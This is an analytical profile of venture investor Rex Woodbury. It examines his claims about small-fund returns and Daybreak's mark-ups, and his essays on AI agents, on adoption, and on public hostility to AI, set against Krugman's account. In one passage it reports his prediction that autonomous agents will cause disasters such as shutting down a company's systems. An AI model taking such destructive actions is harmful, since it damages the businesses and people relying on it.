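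Woodbury divides venture investors into artisans, who work closely with a few young companies, and asset managers, who invest billions and earn large fees. He argues that small funds have better returns, and that limited partners are wrong to give most of their money to the largest firms. In June 2026 he wrote that 91% of the best-performing funds of the past ten years were smaller than $250 million, and 73% were smaller than $100 million.

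These figures mean little unless we know what share of all funds are this small. Suppose 100 of 1,000 funds count as the best, and 91 of those 100 are small. If 900 of the 1,000 funds are small, about 10% of small funds and 9% of large ones are among the best, so size makes almost no difference. If only 700 are small, the shares are 13% and 3%, which is a big advantage for small funds. Woodbury does not give the share of funds that are small, but it seems to be high, since he reports that 30 firms raised 75% of all the money in 2024, and the great majority of firms must have shared the rest. He makes the same mistake with new firms when he says that 73% of top-decile funds are a firm's first or second, because most firms may never raise a third.

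He also compares the annual returns of top funds. He says the best tenth of funds under $250 million return 60% a year, against 36% for the best tenth of those over $500 million. This avoids the problem of shares, but it doesn't show how the typical fund performs. Small funds hold fewer companies and invest earlier, so their results vary more. One huge success can lift a small fund to the top, and a fund without one may lose most of its money. An LP can't pick the best tenth in advance, so they would also need to know the median return and the losses.

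Woodbury has several times cited better evidence, a study by PitchBook and Santé Ventures. It found that funds under $350 million were 50% more likely to return 2.5 times their money than funds over $750 million. The study compares success rates within each group, so the number of small funds doesn't distort the result. But it doesn't show how many small funds lost money, and most may still have missed the 2.5 times mark. For example, if 10% of the large funds reached it, only 15% of the small ones did. Large funds also tend to invest in older companies, which have smaller risks and smaller possible gains.

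Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026) describes a ranking that is some evidence against Woodbury's case for small funds. Across 230,000 investments over 30 years, 5% of venture capitalists made about 90% of the industry's profits. Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, both very large firms, come first by some distance. Firms that invest more money tend to make larger total profits, so this doesn't disprove his claim about returns per dollar. But profits this concentrated suggest that an LP who picks a small fund at random should expect much lower returns than those in Woodbury's examples.

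Woodbury's strongest argument for a small fund is that it can earn a high return from less valuable companies. A $3 billion fund that owns 15% of its companies at exit needs two worth $10 billion each just to return its money, and very few companies reach that value. Daybreak's $33 million fund, with 5% stakes, could return five times its money if its companies were worth $3.3 billion in total. Daybreak is giving up some of this advantage with its $75 million fund, which would need companies worth $7.5 billion in total to earn the same multiple with 5% stakes. Woodbury plans to write larger checks for larger stakes, which would help, but high seed prices make this difficult.

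Woodbury also makes a good point that management fees give venture investors a reason to raise larger funds even if returns suffer. By his figures, the people who run a $1 billion fund earn more from management fees alone than they would earn in total from a $200 million fund that returns four times its money. Woodbury's own fees also rise with the size of his funds, so his LPs have to trust him to stop raising larger ones at some point.

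### Higher valuations and cash

Woodbury reported Daybreak's first mark-up in spring 2024 and eight more in one quarter of 2025. A mark-up is an increase in the recorded value of a stake, usually after new investors pay a higher price. For example, if Daybreak pays $1 million for 10% of a company and a new investor later invests $10 million for 20%, the company is valued at $50 million, including the new money. Daybreak's stake falls to 8% but is worth $4 million on paper.

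Daybreak hasn't received that $4 million and may never get it. One investor set the price by buying a fifth of the company, and later investors often have the right to get their money back first. If the company sold for $20 million, the new investor would take $10 million under that right. Daybreak would get a tenth of the rest, or $1 million, the same amount it put in.

In 2023 Woodbury gave an example of how unreliable such valuations can be. A company valued at 50 times its yearly revenue in the 2021 boom, and growing 20% a year, would need nine years to justify that price if buyers later paid only ten times revenue. Companies are also staying private for longer, which delays cash returns. PitchBook (2026) doubts that proposed US legislation to make going public easier will by itself persuade the most sought-after startups to do so.

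In September 2025 Woodbury wrote that the first fund was "safely out of the J-curve". A new fund usually shows a loss at first, because it pays fees before its companies have had time to grow, and then its value rises. Woodbury's first fund was therefore probably worth more on paper than its investors had paid in. He added that other fund managers' three early favourites often all fail to end up among their best investments.

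His updates report no company sales or payments to LPs. This is normal for a fund that started in late 2023, since seed investments often take most of a decade to pay off. Woodbury had promised a "three-year update" for September 2026, but none has turned up. The June announcement is his latest full account of the firm, and it doesn't include the first fund's returns.

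## What Woodbury argues about AI, work and public opinion

Daybreak's returns depend on whether people and companies use the AI products its startups build. Much of Woodbury's writing on AI is about what makes them willing to use such products.

### Cake mixes and control

In *The "Egg Theory" of AI Agents*, published in Digital Native in spring 2024, Woodbury compares AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to instant cake mix. He says the first mixes sold poorly because they made baking so easy that people felt guilty, and that sales soared after manufacturers had customers add an egg. He concludes that most AI products should leave the user something to do, because people like control, "or at least the illusion of control".

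An agent that books flights, for example, should offer three options and let the traveller choose. One that pays a small firm's invoices should ask the owner to approve them first, even though Woodbury thinks the agent would probably do the job better than the owner. Users of the image generator Midjourney write a request and pick one of four pictures, and the software does the slow part in between.

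Digital Native's follow-up, *The Egg Theory, Applied*, had come out by 11 September 2024, when the blogger sippey (2024) recommended it in *rex woodbury on the egg theory*. The follow-up applies the idea to three unnamed Daybreak companies. One makes software for fertility doctors. Woodbury thinks the software should show that similar patients benefited from more hormones and let the doctor decide, rather than simply order a higher dose.

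Historians accept only part of the cake-mix story. Sales doubled between 1947 and 1953 and levelled off only in the late 1950s, according to the fact-checking site Snopes, which relies on the food historian Laura Shapiro. General Mills, the maker of Betty Crocker mixes, asked the marketing expert Ernest Dichter to find out why more women weren't buying them. He reported that the mixes made women feel self-indulgent, and suggested giving women something to do, such as adding the eggs.

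But fresh eggs also made better cakes. Mixes with dried egg stuck to the pan and often tasted too strongly of egg. UF/IFAS's *A Slice of History* reports that customers already preferred fresh eggs in the 1930s. Pillsbury, the other leading manufacturer, kept the dried egg in its mixes and still did well. It shouldn't have if the fresh egg had saved the product. Minnesota Historical Society's *Betty Crocker Cake Mix* repeats the claim that sales improved after General Mills took Dichter's advice, but this doesn't show whether guilt or taste made the difference.

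In *All In The Mix*, a BackStory podcast interview, Shapiro agrees that the guilt was real, but says advertisers and magazines overcame it with frosting, by presenting decoration as the creative part of making a cake. Her account still supports Woodbury's general point that people like to contribute, but it implies different advice for product designers, because adding an egg is a token step, while frosting is the part everyone sees. Choosing between four Midjourney pictures is more like frosting, and approving a batch of invoices is more like adding an egg. An owner who clicks "approve" mainly to feel in control may not look for mistakes.

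It is also unclear how long the advice will hold. In the follow-up, Woodbury expected people to give up more control as they got used to agents. Six months later, he told Garfinkle that the wish for "some semblance of control" would probably never change. Both could be true if people always want some control but accept less and less of it. A startup would then have to keep working out how much control its users still want.

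### Agents as a third workforce

Digital Native's *The Third Workforce*, from April 2025, divides modern work into three phases. Before about 2000, people worked in offices, and companies such as ADP ran the payroll. Then work moved online, and new companies served it, such as Deel for hiring across borders and Persona for checking identities. In the third phase, workers can also be AI agents that book meetings, run advertising campaigns and write software. Woodbury asks who will provide the equivalent of payroll, tax and identity services for these agents. The article is partly a list of companies he would like someone to start.

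He also makes some deliberately provocative predictions, that most of today's business software will become obsolete, that AI buyers will negotiate with AI sellers, and that agents may one day need labour rights. He expects automated decisions to lead to "many enormous disasters", such as an agent shutting down a company's systems, and expects the developer and the customer to blame each other afterwards.

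His tax example is less convincing. He asks how the government would tax an AI sales representative that brings in $2 million. The company running the agent would already owe tax on its profits, so the money wouldn't escape tax altogether. The harder problem is that governments collect a lot of tax on wages, and would lose some of it if agents replaced well-paid staff.

Others were promoting the same idea. In August 2025, The Star's *Where human labour meets ‘digital labour’* (2025) described a workforce of people and "digital labourers" as largely speculative. It was less speculative by April 2026, when Angelo (2026), in *‘You feel radicalized’*, reported that Clara Shih, a former AI executive at Meta and Salesforce, had watched agents outperform her top workers. Shih has since set up a nonprofit to help Gen Z find jobs. Hers is one executive's experience, but it is close to what Woodbury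 had predicted a year earlier.

Woodbury also thinks agents could speed up economic growth. By his figures, the world economy has doubled about every 20 years for almost a century, or growth of about 3.5% a year. His evidence that growth could speed up is mostly that each new model can do things the last one couldn't. But a better model raises output only once people use it, and by early 2026 Woodbury was stressing how long that takes.

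### The gap between capability and adoption

Digital Native's *5,127 Layers*, from February 2026, is named after a Star Wars planet whose inhabitants have built their city upwards in layers. Woodbury complains that people in technology talk as if society could jump straight to the top. He argues that they confuse what AI can do now with how people will use it now, and that adoption takes much longer because of regulation, bureaucracy and habit. He notes that only 20% of shopping happens online a quarter of a century after Amazon went public, that half of households still have cable television, and that electric vehicles make up only 10% of car sales.

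He therefore expects AI to help workers before it replaces them. He expects hiring to slow, but not mass layoffs, and he thinks demand for software engineers will rise because cheaper software will make companies want more of it. That is possible, but if AI makes each engineer ten times as productive, companies will have to want more than ten times as much software before they need more engineers.

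The comparison with older technologies probably makes AI adoption look slower than it is. People have to buy an electric car, while they can open a chatbot on a phone they already own. One in three Americans has used ChatGPT within a little over three years of its release, which is fast, though Woodbury cites the figure as a sign of how early it is. He is more convincing about companies, which have to train staff and change how they work.

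A hiring slowdown can also do a lot of harm without any layoffs. Graduates who can't find a first job aren't counted in the layoffs that Woodbury thinks we will avoid. He does worry that investors will prosper while salaried and hourly workers struggle. He saw signs of this in the public's anger at AI, and returned to the subject a month later.

### Five causes of the hostility

Woodbury begins Digital Native's *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, published on 11 March 2026, with the angry comments about AI he kept finding on TikTok. He gives five causes of this hostility, and the first two are mostly bad timing. ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, when Facebook's privacy scandals, research on Instagram and mental health, and losses on crypto had already turned people against technology companies. Many Americans also felt bad about the economy and didn't want a new technology that might take their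 jobs.

The third cause is that AI threatens creative workers, who shape public opinion. The fourth is a taste for authenticity. Woodbury sees it in the revival of vinyl records, film cameras and simple phones, and AI seems fake by comparison.

He thinks the fifth, a threat to people's identity, is probably the most important. He explains it with Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a pyramid with food and safety at the bottom and self-fulfilment at the top. Earlier machines took over physical and clerical work, which he places near the bottom, while AI can write, draw and code, skills many people are proud of. A graphic designer may feel diminished when software makes a better image in seconds.

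This is plausible, but it overstates the contrast with earlier machines. The textile workers who fought the new machines in the 1810s were often skilled craftsmen who could take pride in their trade. Woodbury also mentions critics who feared that the phonograph would put an end to amateur music-making. And because work pays for food and rent, losing a job affects a designer's needs at the bottom of the pyramid as well as the top.

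TikTok comments are also weak evidence of how much influence the anger has. In Digital Native's *Techno-Optimism and Horizon Expansion* (February 2025), Woodbury predicted that Adrien Brody would lose the best actor Oscar because the makers of *The Brutalist* had used AI to improve his Hungarian accent. Brody won. In the 2026 essay, Woodbury mentions that people on TikTok still complain about the award, but not that he had expected the complaints to decide it.

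### Krugman's explanation and the polls

In an essay also titled *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, apparently published a few months later, the economist Paul Krugman agrees that technology companies had lost the public's trust before ChatGPT and that people fear for their jobs. But he blames the AI industry much more than Woodbury does. He argues that its leaders predicted mass unemployment partly to impress investors and frighten businesses into buying, and that employers and companies such as Google push AI on people who never asked for it. He also points to the land, electricity and water that data centres use, and to the public's expectation that AI will make the very rich even richer.

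Woodbury writes that AI "had bad luck with its timing", while Krugman thinks its makers earned much of the hostility. Krugman can't easily prove why executives made their predictions, since they may have believed them. Krugman's other causes are easier to check, and Woodbury's essay leaves out two of them, data centres and compulsory use. Woodbury discussed inequality in February, but it isn't one of the five causes he gives in March.

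The polls Krugman cites show that the hostility goes well beyond TikTok. In a recent Pew Research Center survey, many more American adults expected AI to be bad for society than good for it. More also expected it to be bad than good for them personally, but by a smaller margin. If the threat to identity were the main cause of the hostility, we might expect people to worry at least as much about themselves as about society. The difference is a little more consistent with concern about inequality and other people's jobs, though people are often gloomier about the country than about their own lives.

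A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 57% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their neighbourhood and only 14% would support one. Two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans were opposed. Some opponents would object to any large industrial building nearby, but data centres still seem to be the biggest omission from Woodbury's list.

The two writers also differ on how hostility and adoption are related. Woodbury thinks hostility will slow adoption because many people refuse to use AI. In Krugman's account, adoption can cause hostility, for example when an employer requires staff to use a tool they dislike. Use and resentment could then grow together, so companies couldn't take rising use as a sign that people were becoming less hostile.

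### Does technology always win?

Woodbury places the backlash against AI in a long history of resistance to new technology. Socrates feared that writing would weaken memory, and the Swiss scientist Conrad Gessner warned that printing would overload the mind. Later critics attacked newspapers, the phonograph, cars and television. Near the end of the essay, he writes that AI will of course win, because "Technology always wins!"

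All of these technologies succeeded, so they can't show that technology always does. A fair test would include technologies that failed or that governments abandoned. Supersonic airliners stopped carrying passengers in 2003, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. The essay itself mentions a failure, the "expensive JPEGs" (digital collectibles sold as crypto tokens) on which many people lost money. AI is far more useful than those were and will almost certainly keep spreading, but that is because of what it can do and has little to do with the success of the printing press.

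The public can also change a technology that it can't stop. Woodbury notes that in the four years after the First World War, cars killed more Americans than had died in battle in France. He thinks people were right to worry, but that the worry made no difference because cars were here to stay. Yet driving tests, traffic laws and seat belts later made cars much safer. That history fits better with what he wrote in February 2025, that trying to stop technology is useless and people should work on shaping it.

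Krugman doubts that the public usually starts out hostile. Pew found very positive views of computers and technology in 1999. In 2015, 71% of Americans said technology companies had a positive effect on the country, while 17% said the effect was negative. Woodbury's older examples come mostly from individual thinkers and critics, whose views may not have been widely shared. He accepts that the hostility to AI is unusually strong.

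### Five remedies

Woodbury calls his advice a "PR fix", and four of his five remedies are about how companies present AI. He says they should emphasise life-saving uses, such as detecting cancer early, and talk about customers' problems instead of the size of their models. Farmers, accountants and home health aides should speak for AI in advertisements, because the public distrusts venture capitalists and technology executives. He also wants companies to keep people visible in AI products, and suggests that Pixar hold a contest for the best animated short made with AI tools.

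Some of this is sensible, since a nurse cares more about finishing her paperwork early than about which model the software uses. But Woodbury's suggested slogan, that a product "eliminates 4 hours of busywork", could alarm someone paid by the hour. He also says some Daybreak companies have quietly switched their web addresses from .ai to .com. This may help them sell, but customers who resent having AI forced on them would probably resent it more if they thought a company had hidden it. None of these four remedies would save a designer's job, let people opt out of AI or reduce the water a data centre uses.

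Woodbury writes that founders and investors like to cite data showing that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, but that this "doesn't matter to someone losing their job". He thinks the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed weaving frames, probably understood that the machines would eventually make society better off, but they also understood that their own lives would get worse right away.

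This is a concession from someone who invests in AI, and it goes further than his earlier writing. In February 2023 Woodbury cited the orchestras that lost their work when films got sound as an example of short-term pain for some and long-term gain for many. In 2026 he wants the industry to acknowledge the losses and campaign for money to retrain workers. He doesn't say who should pay, how workers would live while retraining or what they should train for. The last question is especially difficult because AI may be able to do the new job before they finish training for it.

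### Optimism, regulation and the dangers of AI

Woodbury calls himself a techno-optimist, mainly because he thinks AI can make expensive services cheaper. In February 2025 he gave the example of a Daybreak company that builds tools for wealth managers, who he says spend less than a fifth of their time meeting clients. If AI did their preparation, they could take on clients with less than $1 million. He cites a McKinsey forecast that the United States will be short of about 100,000 advisers by 2034, so here AI might fill a gap without putting many people out of work. In other services, salaries make up most of the high price, so lowering it may mean employing fewer people or paying them less.

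Woodbury told Knight-Hennessy Scholars in late 2025 that AI would make life much better but that "we also probably need some good policies and regulations in place". He thinks much of the apparent anger at technology or capitalism is really anger at the lack of rules. He sets out his position most fully in the February 2025 essay, where he calls for AI safeguards, regulation of the largest technology companies and policies on income inequality. In the same essay, he complains that people now associate techno-optimism with libertarianism and Donald Trump.

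He states these goals without specifying the rules he wants. For instance, he doesn't say whether developers should have to test their models before release, or who should pay when an agent causes damage. Retraining is the closest he comes to a specific policy, so it is hard to tell which AI bill he would support.

Woodbury says little about misuse of AI or loss of human control over it. The 2023 essay mentions the atomic bomb and deepfakes in passing, and the disasters he predicts in *The Third Workforce* are business failures. In the Knight-Hennessy interview, he described a television series in which a hedge fund exploits an AI copy of a trader, then said that AI copies of real people need guardrails. None of these pieces discusses AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons or systems that people can no longer stop, and neither does Newman's July 2026 letter on founders and AI agents, which Woodbury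 published. These pieces are mostly about products, markets and founders, so the omission isn't evidence that he thinks the dangers are small.

### His financial interest

Woodbury told Garfinkle that he is an investor who writes, not the reverse. He makes money if companies that apply AI succeed, and some of his arguments favor those companies. If people dislike AI mainly because of bad timing and poor advertising, startups can respond without changing their products much. If adoption depends on good design and patient work with customers, a small company has a better chance against the big AI labs.

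Other arguments serve his interests less. He tells venture capitalists to stop speaking for AI, asks for regulation and admits that some workers will be worse off. These positions make the essays more credible than simple promotion, although a calmer public would still help his companies.

He usually discloses the connection. He says in the introduction to each of his essays on AI agents, adoption and public hostility that he is building Daybreak, and he identifies the companies in the second cake-mix essay as Daybreak's without naming them. The February 2025 essay is partly an advertisement, since it describes three portfolio companies and gives his email address for possible customers and employees. He also disclosed Index's investment in Flagship in 2023. In June 2026 Digital Native named two companies it had covered, Sandstone and Nourish, as having a type of founder Daybreak likes to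 back.

*The Third Workforce* is less open, praising Persona without mentioning that Woodbury worked with the company at Index. Whether he still stands to gain from that investment isn't public. Digital Native reported that the essay also led to one of Daybreak's 2025 investments.
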